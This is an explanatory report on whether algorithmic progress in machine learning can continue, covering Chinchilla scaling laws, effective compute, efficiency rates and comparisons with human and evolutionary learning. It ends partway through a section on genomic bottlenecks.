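# Whether algorithmic progress in machine learning can continue, and what evidence would show it

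## What algorithmic progress is and what its continuing would mean

Algorithmic progress in machine learning means that better methods, rather than faster chips, reduce the computation needed to train a system to a fixed level of ability. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) names it as one of three drivers of AI, along with data and the amount of computation available to developers. Researchers disagree about how long it can continue, and forecasts of AI depend on the answer. One common argument for expecting more of it is that people learn language from far less text than machines use. The usual reply is that people inherit much of this ability through evolution. Other researchers instead measure the machines directly, using the same few quantities.

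### Compute, parameters, data and loss

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set by training. To train a language model, a program feeds the network a stretch of text, compares the network's prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of one) with the token that came next, and adjusts every parameter so that the prediction would have been slightly better. It repeats this for billions or trillions of tokens. The loss is the average error of these predictions. A loss of 2, in the usual units, means that the network typically gave the correct token a probability of about one in seven.

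Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For an ordinary language model with N parameters and D tokens of training data, it is roughly 6 × N × D. Chinchilla, a model from 2022, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. A faster or cheaper chip lowers the price of each operation but doesn't change the number of operations, so this measure excludes hardware progress.

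Loss falls in a regular way as N and D grow. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results, now the best-known scaling law:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the extra error from the network's limited size, which shrinks as the number of parameters, N, grows. B/D^b is the extra error from limited training data. The constants A, B, a and b come from fitting the curve to experiments. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected values are E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. With these values, the formula gives Chinchilla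 a loss of 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97.

If a developer splits a compute budget between parameters (N) and data (D) to minimize loss, the loss depends only on compute. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) derives the result, L = E + K/C^k, where C is training compute, K is a constant and k = ab/(a + b). With the corrected values, k is about 0.18. Returns to compute therefore diminish steeply, since halving the part of the loss above E takes about fifty times the compute.

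The formula is an approximation, and *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different form that has lower errors in most of its comparisons. The practical advice drawn from the formula, to use about 20 tokens of data per parameter, has held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that it still holds when the underlying parameter counts contain sizeable errors. More seriously, the formula describes only the first long stage of training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, observe that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after that stage, for which no equally settled formula exists.

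### Efficiency gains and effective compute

On a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis and ability on the vertical axis, the curve for any one method rises to the right. A better method reaches each level of ability with less compute, so its curve lies further left. The size of that shift is the efficiency gain. If the new method needs a third of the compute, the gain is 3x.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain from a new method formally. If the old method uses compute C, the gain is the number f(C) for which the new method performs equally well using only C/f(C). If f(C) is the same at every C, the whole curve of performance against compute shifts left by one factor. f(C) may instead grow with C, in which case the improvement is scale-dependent and no single number describes it.

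Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain over some reference method. With a 3x gain, 10^24 FLOP is equivalent to 3 × 10^24 FLOP under the old method. Hernandez and Brown multiplied a 300,000-fold increase in the compute used in the largest AI experiments between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold efficiency improvement on an image-recognition task, which gave a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They called this estimate speculative because it applies a gain measured on one task to quite different systems.

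Chinchilla itself is an example of a gain. Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, used about as much compute. With the corrected constants, the formula gives a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. The difference is small, but a model with Chinchilla's proportions would need only about half of Gopher's compute to reach a loss of 2.00. This gain required only a better choice of size and no new kind of network. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the revised scaling advice gave a 2x to 4x saving in compute for the large models of the time.

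A released model may have been trained with more compute than its ability required. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed compute budget. Developers often train a smaller model on far more text than that, because a smaller model is cheaper to serve to users. Estimates of how efficient training methods are have to allow for this if they are based on released models.

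Better data shifts the curve too. A developer can filter out worthless text, write exercises aimed at a particular skill, or train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation). Like a better architecture or optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters), better data gives the same ability for less compute. The effects look the same from outside, so most published estimates measure them together. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calls the total "software progress" in its *Gradient Updates* newsletter and considers the usual label, "algorithmic progress", a bit of a misnomer. Here, algorithmic progress means only the part that comes from architectures, optimisers and training methods.

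The distinction matters most with distillation. DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, using 3% of BERT's training compute. On the graph, that is a gain of more than thirtyfold. But BERT had to be trained first, so a developer who already has the most capable model cannot use distillation to go beyond it.

### Compute efficiency and sample efficiency

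Everything so far concerns compute efficiency, which is how little training compute a method needs to reach a given level of ability. Sample efficiency is how little data or experience it needs to reach that level. Training compute equals the number of examples processed times the operations used on each, so a method that needs fewer examples saves compute only if the operations per example rise by a smaller factor than the number of examples falls. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, needed 11 times fewer passes through the training images than its predecessor AlexNet to reach the same accuracy. Each pass took about 2.6 times as many operations, and Hernandez and Brown put the net saving in compute at 4.3x.

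The exchange can also be unfavourable. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how well a language model could do with only 200 million tokens of text if compute were unlimited. They ran through the text up to 16 times and used much larger networks than is usually recommended. To stop those networks from memorising the text, they penalised large parameter values up to thirty times more strongly than is standard. They also trained several networks separately and averaged their predictions. They estimated that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to match the result.

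That figure is the limit the fitted curve approaches as the number and size of the networks, and the compute needed to train them, grow without bound. Training even one network with 1.4 billion parameters for eight passes through the text took about 1,100 times as many operations as training a network of the recommended size for one pass. The recipe improves sample efficiency but worsens compute efficiency, so a developer with plenty of fresh text and a fixed number of chips would do worse by adopting it.

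The comparison with people is mainly about sample efficiency, whereas algorithmic progress is defined by compute. An argument from one to the other requires a premise linking the two.

### Rates, and why forecasters care

Researchers report efficiency gains as a yearly factor, a halving time for required compute or a doubling time for effective compute, and each can be converted into the others. If required compute falls by a factor of 3 each year, it halves about every 7.6 months and falls by a factor of 243 over five years. Ho and colleagues estimated a similar halving time of roughly eight months for language models between 2012 and 2023, though other estimates are much higher or lower.

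| Fall in required compute per year | Time to halve it | Total fall in five years | Time per order of magnitude (a factor of ten) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 12 months | 32x | 3.3 years |
| 3x | 7.6 months | 243x | 2.1 years |
| 10x | 3.6 months | 100,000x | 1 year |

Small disagreements about the yearly rate compound quickly. Forecasts based on 3x and 2x a year differ nearly eightfold after five years.

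Algorithmic progress matters first because it hastens the arrival of abilities that depend on reaching some level of effective compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1x a year. At that rate, training compute alone takes around six and a half years to grow 10,000-fold. If algorithmic efficiency also improves 3x a year, effective compute grows 10,000-fold in under four years.

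More actors can also reach a given ability as the compute it requires falls. If an ability takes 10^26 FLOP today and the requirement falls threefold each year, it would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in five years, less than Chinchilla used in 2022. This is a problem for governments whose rules apply only above a fixed amount of compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that such thresholds would have to come down as methods improve, and that dangerous training could eventually fit on clusters too small for anyone to monitor.

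How far this goes depends on who has the better methods. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with little compute catch up with the leaders, and assumes that efficiency gains are available to all of them. It acknowledges that catching up could slow substantially if leading companies keep their innovations secret. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that a meaningful part of the gains is proprietary. Efficiency gains therefore bring an ability within reach of other developers, but not necessarily as fast as the table suggests.

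### Four claims

The claim that algorithmic progress "can continue" may mean any of four things, and people often treat evidence for a weaker version as evidence for a stronger one.

The first claim is that some gains remain, meaning that there are methods, not yet found or not yet in use, that need less compute than today's best. This would be false only if present methods had already reached the minimum compute possible. A mathematical proof would establish such a minimum, and many years of well-funded search without result would strongly suggest one. The scaling law does not contain one. E limits how low the loss can go, but A, B, a and b describe one family of methods, and a different method can have different values. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found that developers differed by up to 61x in the compute they needed for the same capability, and presents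 the variation among each developer's own models as a possible sign of room for improvement. The 61x difference shows how much the least efficient developers could gain by copying the most efficient, so it is only limited evidence that the most efficient could improve further.

Claim 2 is that several orders of magnitude of progress remain, where "several" means at least three, or a further thousandfold fall in required compute. If the minimum compute required were a hundredth of what today's best methods use, claim 1 would be true and claim 2 false. Claim 2 does not specify a rate of progress. A thousandfold gain would take a little over six years at 3x a year, but claim 2 would also be true if it took half a century.

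Claim 3 is a forecast that gains will continue at the recent rate, so it needs a time span. Two more years at 3x per year require only a ninefold gain, while ten more years require 59,000x, so claim 3 can hold over a decade only if claim 2 is true. Claim 3 can fail even with plenty of room left, if the remaining ideas are harder to find than the earlier ones were. The sign would be a halving time that lengthens, say from eight months to two years, and stays there long enough to rule out measurement noise. The forecast also includes the effects of whatever growth in budgets and research staff is likely.

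Claim 4 is that gains would continue even if compute stopped growing. It would be false if progress faded once compute levelled off, which could happen because researchers need compute to test their ideas, or because some improvements reach their full benefit only in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that further gains from such scale-dependent improvements require continued investment in compute. Even slow gains would satisfy the wording of claim 4, but forecasts depend on whether gains would continue at close to the recent rate. Past data can't test this directly, because compute grew throughout the period that people have measured.

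Claim 4 is still weaker than what *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress without growth in human labour, compute or any other outside input. Claim 4 requires only that gains continue, and it allows the number of human researchers to grow.

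## Human learning as evidence that better algorithms exist

Many writers on AI treat human learning as an existence proof: people already manage with far less text than language models do, so a method that needs less must be possible. Written out, the argument runs:

1. People reach general competence with less data, or with less computation, than machines need for comparable ability.
2. The brain is a physical system, and learning is something it physically does.
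3. Engineers could reproduce whatever makes that learning efficient on hardware they can build.
4. So machine learning has room to improve.

Hardly anyone in this debate disputes that the brain is physical, but the step from brains to buildable hardware usually goes unstated, and it could fail. A method that suits neurons may suit chips badly, so a faithful imitation would need many more operations than the brain seems to use. Most of the disagreement, though, is about whether people really learn from less data or compute, and this argument has two versions. The data version uses word counts, which are fairly easy to make, to draw a conclusion about sample efficiency. The compute version draws a conclusion about computation directly, but it depends on an estimate of how many operations a brain performs, which nobody can observe.

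If the argument is sound, it supports the first of the four claims set out earlier, that some gains remain. The compute version could also support the second, that several orders of magnitude remain, provided the gap between brains and machines is at least a thousandfold. The argument can't support the claims about pace, because an efficient brain could exist whether researchers match it next year or never, and however much compute they need to do so. If the argument fails, that wouldn't show that progress is nearly over, because there could be better methods that no animal uses.

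### How much data a person takes in

Dwarkesh Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) uses a simple calculation to compare the words a person encounters with the data used to train AI models. Someone who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour encounters roughly 200 million by adulthood. Patel, who interviews AI researchers for his podcast, estimates that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. If a word counts as one token, ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times what a person gets, and a hundred trillion is 500,000 times.

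These ratios compare learners that learn different things. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, a speculative essay on why brains and artificial networks differ, observes that even a weak language model of 2024 had far broader knowledge than any individual. Nobody learns dozens of languages and the contents of a medical library from 200 million words. Some of the trillions of tokens used in training go toward breadth that a person never acquires, and there is no good measurement of how many.

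Breadth can't be the whole explanation, though, because machines also need a great deal of data to learn a single skill. By Patel's account, developers hire at least hundreds of experts for each skill they want to add, to write worked examples and marking schemes. The model then attempts each practice task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. Even after reading most of the internet, a model still needs far more expert help to add a skill than an educated adult needs to learn another programming language.

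Patel also gives the example of a teenager, who learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even if all 16 years of earlier physical experience count as training, he puts the total at least three to four orders of magnitude below what Waymo and Tesla have used. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the network that steers the car has to be small enough to run on the car's own computer, and small networks need more data than large ones to reach the same performance.

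The most common objection to the word count is that it leaves out almost everything a child experiences. Children encounter words together with sights, sounds, touch and movement, which supply much of the words' meaning. Patel estimates that including the senses would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. A ten-trillion-token training set is only 100 times larger than a hundred billion sensory tokens. Estimates based on the raw number of bits entering the eyes and ears can close the gap altogether.

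The number of raw bits a person receives is a poor measure of how much there is to learn from them. Someone sitting at a screen receives an enormous stream of visual data, but nearly all of it is predictable from the moment before. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* points out that attempts to measure the information in an image usually give the equivalent of a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, and that fairly small networks can learn to handle images.

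Blind and deaf people provide a better test of whether the volume of sensory data makes people intelligent. Vision supplies by far the largest share of raw sensory data, so someone blind from birth receives much less. If volume made people intelligent, blindness should reduce intelligence severely. Patel and *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* both report that it doesn't. Patel holds that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, while the essay reports much worse performance on language tasks but reasoning ability that often remains normal.

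Patel also argues that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. He gives no count for them, and signed conversation is language too, so this claim is less certain. The test also removes only one sense at a time. A blind child still handles objects, moves around and hears people talk about what they are doing. The evidence therefore counts against explanations based on the volume of sensory data, but it doesn't show that a person could become competent from 200 million words alone.

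### Whether the brain's size explains the difference

Machines might learn from as little data as people do, without a new algorithm, once they are big enough. Larger networks learn more from each token, and the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If each synapse counts as one parameter, the brain has some 20 times the 5 trillion parameters that Patel assumes for a leading model.

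The scaling law from the previous section, L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, allows a check. Call A/N^a the size error and B/D^b the data error. At a fixed compute budget, 1% more parameters means about 1% less data. That trade lowers the size error by a% of itself and raises the data error by b% of itself. At the best split the two effects cancel:

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The size error is then b/a times the data error, and together they come to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. If the number of parameters now becomes unlimited, the size error vanishes. The developer can cut the data until the data error alone has grown to the old total. Calling the smaller amount of data D′:

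B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

The saving is 8.5x with the exponents Hoffmann and colleagues published (a = 0.34, b = 0.28) and 7.1x with the corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues (a = 0.348, b = 0.366). Patel uses the original constants and rounds the result to 10x.

A network of finite size saves less data than an unlimited one. Under the corrected fit, a model with 5 trillion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens could reach the same loss with about 21 trillion tokens if it were enlarged to the size of the brain, but that is still 100,000 times a person's exposure to words. The formula also predicts that an unlimited network trained on 200 million tokens would have a loss of about 3.7, which means it would give the correct token a typical probability of one in 42, compared with one in seven for Chinchilla.

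Patel concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve. For ordinary training of current networks, the calculation does show that size alone can't explain a 50,000-fold gap. But some of its assumptions are doubtful.

Patel's limit assumes a starting model with the best proportion of parameters to data for the compute spent. Extra size saves much more data in the small models that developers train on unusually large amounts of text. For a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, the corrected formula implies that unlimited parameters would cut the data requirement about a hundredfold. Patel's own figures of 5 trillion parameters and up to a few hundred trillion tokens are close enough to the best proportion for his limit to be roughly right.

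The formula also has to hold far outside the range of the experiments behind it. Hoffmann and colleagues used between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens, and most of their models had several tokens per parameter or more. A brain with 10^14 synapses that receives one item of data a second for 30 years has about one item for every 100,000 synapses. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fitted badly for the models with the fewest tokens per parameter, which are the closest in the experiments to the brain's ratio. The five lowest, all under 0.4, had losses up to 70% higher than other models trained with similar compute. The researchers could not explain this and left the five out of their main fit.

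Another assumption is that developers keep training networks in the usual way. The fit comes from models that saw each piece of text once, so it doesn't cover methods like those of Kim and colleagues, who repeated the text and averaged several networks. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes a larger departure. It suggests that brains generalise well because they are enormous networks that learn in large, unstable steps from a small and varied stream of experience. A machine version would perform badly for most of its training and then settle into a solution that generalises. The essay proposes testing this by training models of several trillion parameters for relatively few steps at high learning rates, but it reports no such experiment. It also notes that nobody knows how large a network must become before extra size stops improving its sample efficiency.

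Finally, the calculation uses loss to measure ability, but people are poor at predicting the next token. According to the essay, even GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, seems to be better at it than people are, though it is far worse than them at nearly everything else. Two learners with equal loss may therefore differ greatly in competence, and the amount of data a learner needs to reach a given loss may be a poor guide to how much it needs to acquire a given skill.

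The replies about sensory data and about size can also be combined. The comparison most favourable to machines leaves only a 14-fold gap. It sets ten trillion training tokens against a hundred billion sensory tokens and assumes a network of unlimited size. The least favourable comparison leaves a gap of around 70,000-fold. A gap in sample efficiency probably exists, since adding a single skill takes so much data, but its size is uncertain by more than three orders of magnitude.

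### How much computation a lifetime takes

The compute version needs an estimate of the brain's computation. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses a common one in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The paper assumes that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP a second and that lifetime learning takes 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds. That gives 10^24 FLOP, less than twice the training compute of Chinchilla.

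This estimate allows a rough comparison of compute as well as words. A model with 5 trillion parameters uses about 3 × 10^13 operations on each token of training. A brain at 10^15 FLOP a second uses about 6 × 10^23 operations by the age of 18, or nearly 3 × 10^15 for each of its 200 million words, which is around 100 times as many as the model uses per token. If the model reads 100 trillion tokens, it needs 500,000 times as many words as the brain but only about 5,000 times as much compute, so the ratio of words can be a misleading measure of the difference in computation. Many large models use only part of their network for each token, which would reduce the compute ratio further.

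Forethought instead compares a person with a future AI system. Its paper models what would happen if AI took over improving AI software while the supply of chips stayed fixed. It starts with a system that could replace each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Forethought assumes that the system does as much research per operation as a human expert's brain. It also assumes that training the system takes 10^28 FLOP, a tenth of what Epoch AI expected the largest company to be able to use by 2030. Training would therefore take four orders of magnitude more computation than the estimated 10^24 FLOP for human learning.

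Either number could be wrong by a lot, so Forethought widens its estimate of the gap from four orders of magnitude to a range of two to six. The gap would be two if the brain does 10^17 FLOP a second rather than 10^15, or if the first such system needs only 10^26 FLOP.

The second possibility exposes a weakness in using this estimate as evidence. The 10^28 figure is an assumption about a system that did not exist when Forethought wrote, and in September 2026 the organisation still described AI matching human researchers as a future event. Suppose that methods improve quickly and the first such system takes 10^25 FLOP. The gap to human learning would then be one order of magnitude, because developers would already have made most of the gains. The estimate shows how much room for improvement there would be if human-level research ability required 10^28 FLOP, and someone sceptical of the existence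 proof might dispute that requirement.

*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* accepts that people plausibly learn with less total compute than machines, but also collects evidence that the brain's learning rule is no better. Researchers have proposed learning rules that neurons could plausibly carry out ever since Donald Hebb's in 1949. According to the essay, these rules have at best matched backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting a network's parameters. Language models also hold far more knowledge than a person does in far fewer connections. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has suggested that GPT-4 may have "a much better learning algorithm than us". If he is right, the brain's advantage comes from something other than its learning rule, such as its size, its experience or what it inherits.

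### How far beyond human learning the limits might lie

Human learning need not be the most efficient kind possible. Forethought lists seven ways to improve on it and guesses a range for each.

| Source of gain | Reasoning | Guessed gain |
|---|---|---|
| More data for the size of the network | A lifetime is too short to train so many synapses fully | 10x to 100,000x |
| More relevant data | An expert spends at most about 8 hours a day learning the field | 3x to 10x |
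| Better data | Most teaching is far from the best possible, and AI could write better material | 3x to 300x |
| Freedom from biological constraints | Signals in the brain are slow, and synapses adjust using only nearby information | 3x to 100x |
| Combining the best human variations | People differ widely in ability, and no one has all the favourable genes | 3x to 10x |
| A better learning algorithm | Evolution searches blindly and often settles for clumsy solutions | 3x to 30x |
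| Better coordination | Copies of an AI could share internal states instead of talking | 3x to 10x |

Multiplying the low guesses gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ones gives about 14. Forethought finds 14 extreme and suspects that some gains are counted twice, so it lowers the top of the range to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude between the future system and human learning gives a total of 6 to 16. Since effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, Forethought describes this total as 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate. That describes the size of the possible improvement and doesn't predict how long it would take.

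Even if the total is accurate, it does not measure algorithmic progress as this report defines it. More relevant and better data count as software progress, and account for 1 to 3.5 of the orders of magnitude in the table. Better coordination improves what a group of trained systems can do together but does not reduce the cost of training one.

Forethought intends the four to ten orders of magnitude to mean greater ability from the same training compute, whereas Claim 2 is about a fall in the compute needed for a fixed ability. That fall could be much smaller, because it runs into hard limits. For example, no method could train a human-level system using only as many operations as GPT-4 uses to produce one token. A ten-billion-fold gain in Forethought's sense would therefore not establish a ten-billion-fold fall in required compute.

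Forethought says the estimate involves "a fair amount of guesswork" and calls the distance to the limits a massive remaining uncertainty. It notes that the largest efficiency gain Epoch had documented was a reduction of about two orders of magnitude, over three years, in the compute needed to match GPT-2. No documented gain is close to ten orders of magnitude. But Forethought also thinks that some items in the table, such as freedom from biological constraints, could exceed their upper guesses.

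Readers challenged both points in public comments. One asked why a better learning algorithm should be worth 3x to 30x rather than 300x or three million, when no known physical limit rules out the larger numbers. The lead author replied that he had asked knowledgeable people for their guesses and had others review them, and he agreed that the true uncertainty was wider than his ranges. Another reader observed that the two-orders-of-magnitude record concerns a fixed level of ability, so it is a poor guide to gains in ability. The author accepted this, which removes one of his reasons for caution. The same reader cited as a precedent the cost of transistors, which fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. The author answered that transistors started out far worse than what evolution had produced, whereas the gains in the table begin at the human level.

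After these exchanges, the list is still useful as an inventory of ways human learning is probably not optimal. With one partial exception, the numbers beside the items provide little evidence.

### Economical with data, wasteful with compute

The largest item, the claim that the brain is undertrained, is the exception because Forethought derived part of it from the scaling law. Forethought treats the brain as a network with 10^14 parameters and 10^9 items of data. By the usual formula, training such a network takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the lifetime estimate. Almost all of the network's error comes from the shortage of data, so most of its size is wasted. Reaching the same loss with the least compute would take a much smaller network and more data. Forethought reports a saving of 4.5 orders of magnitude, based on a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu.

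The corrected constants give nearly the same answer, about 4.7. The network that matches the brain's predicted loss with the least compute has around 290 million parameters and trains on 7 billion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP. Compared with that network, the brain uses a seventh of the data and about 49,000 times the compute.

The details give reason to doubt the conclusion. Developers have trained many networks with 290 million parameters on more than 7 billion tokens, and none has anything like a person's general competence. Either the brain follows a curve with different constants, or loss on text is the wrong measure of what people can do. In both cases the figure of 4.5 loses its basis, since it uses constants fitted to machines. Forethought acknowledges that the best proportions for a brain could be completely different. The argument still holds qualitatively, because animals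 can't live for thousands of years to finish training, so there was selection pressure to learn from less experience even if that took much more computation.

The two versions of the existence proof should therefore be judged separately. Copying the brain's proportions would give a machine that needs somewhat less data but vastly more compute, which is the opposite of algorithmic progress. For the word counts to imply that training could use less compute, people's sample efficiency must come from something other than brain size, and that something must still work in a smaller network. The first condition has some support from the unlimited-parameter calculation, in which size alone saves little data, but nobody has tested the second. People also inherit some of their starting point from evolution rather than learning it in their lifetimes, which complicates both versions.

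Recent progress in AI also suggests that compute efficiency and sample efficiency can change independently. The compute needed for a given ability has fallen quickly in the last few years, but Patel doubts that sample efficiency has improved much over the same period. He credits most of the improvement in AI to more and better data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) lists sample efficiency among the areas where AI remains weaker than people. It predicts that AI systems will still be less sample efficient when they first match human researchers overall, because their greater speed, numbers and knowledge will make up for the weakness.

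## How much of human learning evolution supplies

According to the evolution objection, human learning looks efficient only because evolution had already done much of the learning. Everyone alive comes from a line of ancestors whose nervous systems worked well enough for them to survive and reproduce, whereas a language model starts from random numbers. On this view, counting the words a person hears after birth leaves out most of the experience that produced them.

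The objection is hard to dismiss because animals can inherit specific behaviors. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of spiders that build webs, whales that swim and monkeys that fear snakes soon after birth. Human babies can do much less, but the objection requires only that they inherit a prior, meaning assumptions that a learner holds before it sees any data. Babies might assume, for instance, that the world consists of separate objects or that speech is worth attending to. Good assumptions leave fewer possibilities to rule out, so the learner needs fewer examples. If people inherit such assumptions while machines have to learn them from text, people's greater sample efficiency is weak evidence that they have the better way of learning.

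### What people might inherit

Adam Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind neuroscience researcher who now runs Convergent Research, described the possible forms of this inheritance in *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, an interview with Patel. Evolution could have shaped the brain's architecture, meaning which regions exist and how they connect. It could have shaped the initial strengths of connections, or the learning rule that changes them in response to experience. Or it could have built in rewards and other training signals, which determine what the brain learns to do.

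Marblestone suspects that the training signals matter most. Developers usually train a network to reduce one mathematically simple error, such as the error in predicting the next token. He thinks evolution may have produced many separate signals for different parts of the brain that switch on at different ages, which would give a child something like a curriculum.

One difficulty is that people care about things that didn't exist when their brains evolved. Marblestone borrows an answer from Steven Byrnes, a former physicist who works on AI safety. Suppose evolution produced a crude reflex to flinch when something small, dark and fast approaches the skin, and the flinch counts as a penalty. Another part of the brain, perhaps the amygdala, learns to predict the flinch a moment before it happens, using everything the cortex has learned to recognise. Because spiders often come before flinches,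 the predictor starts to respond to the word "spider" as well. The genome had to specify only the reflex and the mechanism for predicting it, and the response to the word was learned during the person's lifetime.

If this is right, a small amount of inherited information could direct a great deal of learning. But Marblestone calls his view a personal hunch and Byrnes's theory very speculative. He also thinks architecture may matter, citing work on vision systems that need less training because their design assumes that objects are bounded by surfaces. He says the possible explanations are hard to tell apart because nobody knows what learning rule the cortex uses.

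### What fits in a genome

The size of the genome limits how much information people can inherit through it. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, so it carries 2 bits, and the total is about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes.

Some sources give other sizes for the human genome. Patel's essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* puts it at 3 gigabytes, which allows a full byte for each base pair, four times the two bits it needs. Shuvaev and colleagues give about 10^9 bits, but they count two bits per base pair for the roundworm *C. elegans*, and the same rule would give six times their figure for humans.

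The brain has far more connections than the genome has bits. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses an estimate of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Storing just one bit for each of 10^14 synapses would require nearly 17,000 times the capacity of the genome. The ratio would be about 4,000 using Patel's figure for the genome and about 100,000 using the figure from Shuvaev and colleagues, so the errors in those figures don't affect the conclusion.

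Much of the genome also has nothing to do with the brain. Patel notes that only 1–2% of it, or 7.5 to 15 megabytes, codes for proteins, but that limit is too strict because some of the remaining DNA controls when and where genes are active, including in the developing brain. Still, the full 750 megabytes is a generous ceiling. At two bytes per parameter, it would hold 375 million parameters, about a quarter as many as the largest version of GPT-2 had in 2019.

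Evolution therefore can't have given people the equivalent of a large trained model, stored parameter by parameter. Patel suggests instead that evolution found good hyperparameters (settings such as a network's size and how fast it learns) and good loss functions, while the equivalent of training the parameters still happens within a lifetime.

Cotra's "genome anchor" is the hypothesis that transformative AI, meaning AI with an enormous effect on the world, needs roughly as many parameters as the genome has bytes, or about 750 million. She assumes that such a system performs about 10^16 FLOP per second of thinking, which works out to about 13 million FLOP per parameter per second. Ordinary networks running at human speed would use between 0.1 and 1,000, so the system would have to reuse each parameter far more often than they do.

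A short rule can specify a large network. For example, "Connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" is only a few words long, but it specifies a grid of any size. The arithmetic rules out an inherited list of connections, but not a short set of inherited rules that builds a useful starting network.

### Squeezing a trained network through a small genome

Shuvaev and colleagues tested how much skill such rules can encode. They used a large artificial network to perform a task and a small one to act as its genome. Given the labels of any two neurons in the large network, the small one produced the strength of the connection between them, so it could generate every connection from far fewer parameters than the large network had connections.

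The researchers first trained the large network briefly on its task. They then trained the small network to reproduce the resulting connections and used it to rebuild the large network. They repeated this cycle (500 times in the image experiments), then measured how well a freshly built large network performed before it was trained.

| Task | Parameters in the large network | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after normal training |
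|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322x | 94% | 98% |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038x | 79% | 98% |
| Sorting photographs into ten categories | 1,369,738 | 92x | 76% | 89% |
| Sorting photographs into ten categories | 1,369,738 | 361x | 56% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10% on either task. In the video game BeamRider, a network of 3.3 million parameters kept nearly all of its performance at 492x compression and still played well at around 3,500x. In a simulation of a running cheetah, a much smaller network started close to its final level, but with only 4.9x compression.

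These results weaken the genome-size reply, since a genome can be hundreds of times smaller than a network and still encode most of its skill. But Shuvaev and colleagues estimate that specifying every connection in the human cortex would take five to six orders of magnitude more information than the genome holds, and their best compression ratio is about three and a half orders of magnitude. Larger networks may compress further, because the smallest possible genome in their scheme grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. However, networks of this kind have many redundant parameters, and ordinary pruning can remove 90% of them with little loss of accuracy. The photograph network also lost more accuracy at 92x compression than the digit network did at 322x.

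The compressed networks started at higher accuracy but didn't learn faster, which is a more serious problem for the evolution objection. When the researchers lined up the training curves for the photograph task from equal levels of accuracy, the curves coincided. The objection needs inheritance to speed up the learning of new things, and the evidence for that is mixed. Networks that inherited their starting point from handwritten digits learned clothing categories slightly more slowly. Inheriting from photographs cut the time to learn house numbers from about 20 epochs (passes through the training data) to one. That was as good as copying every parameter from the photograph network, with 92 times fewer numbers to pass on.

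The simulation also passed acquired knowledge to the next generation, which biological evolution generally can't do. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, prevented this. They let each network in a population learn for a while, then chose parents by how well the networks performed. The offspring inherited their parents' starting parameters, with small random changes, but nothing their parents had learned.

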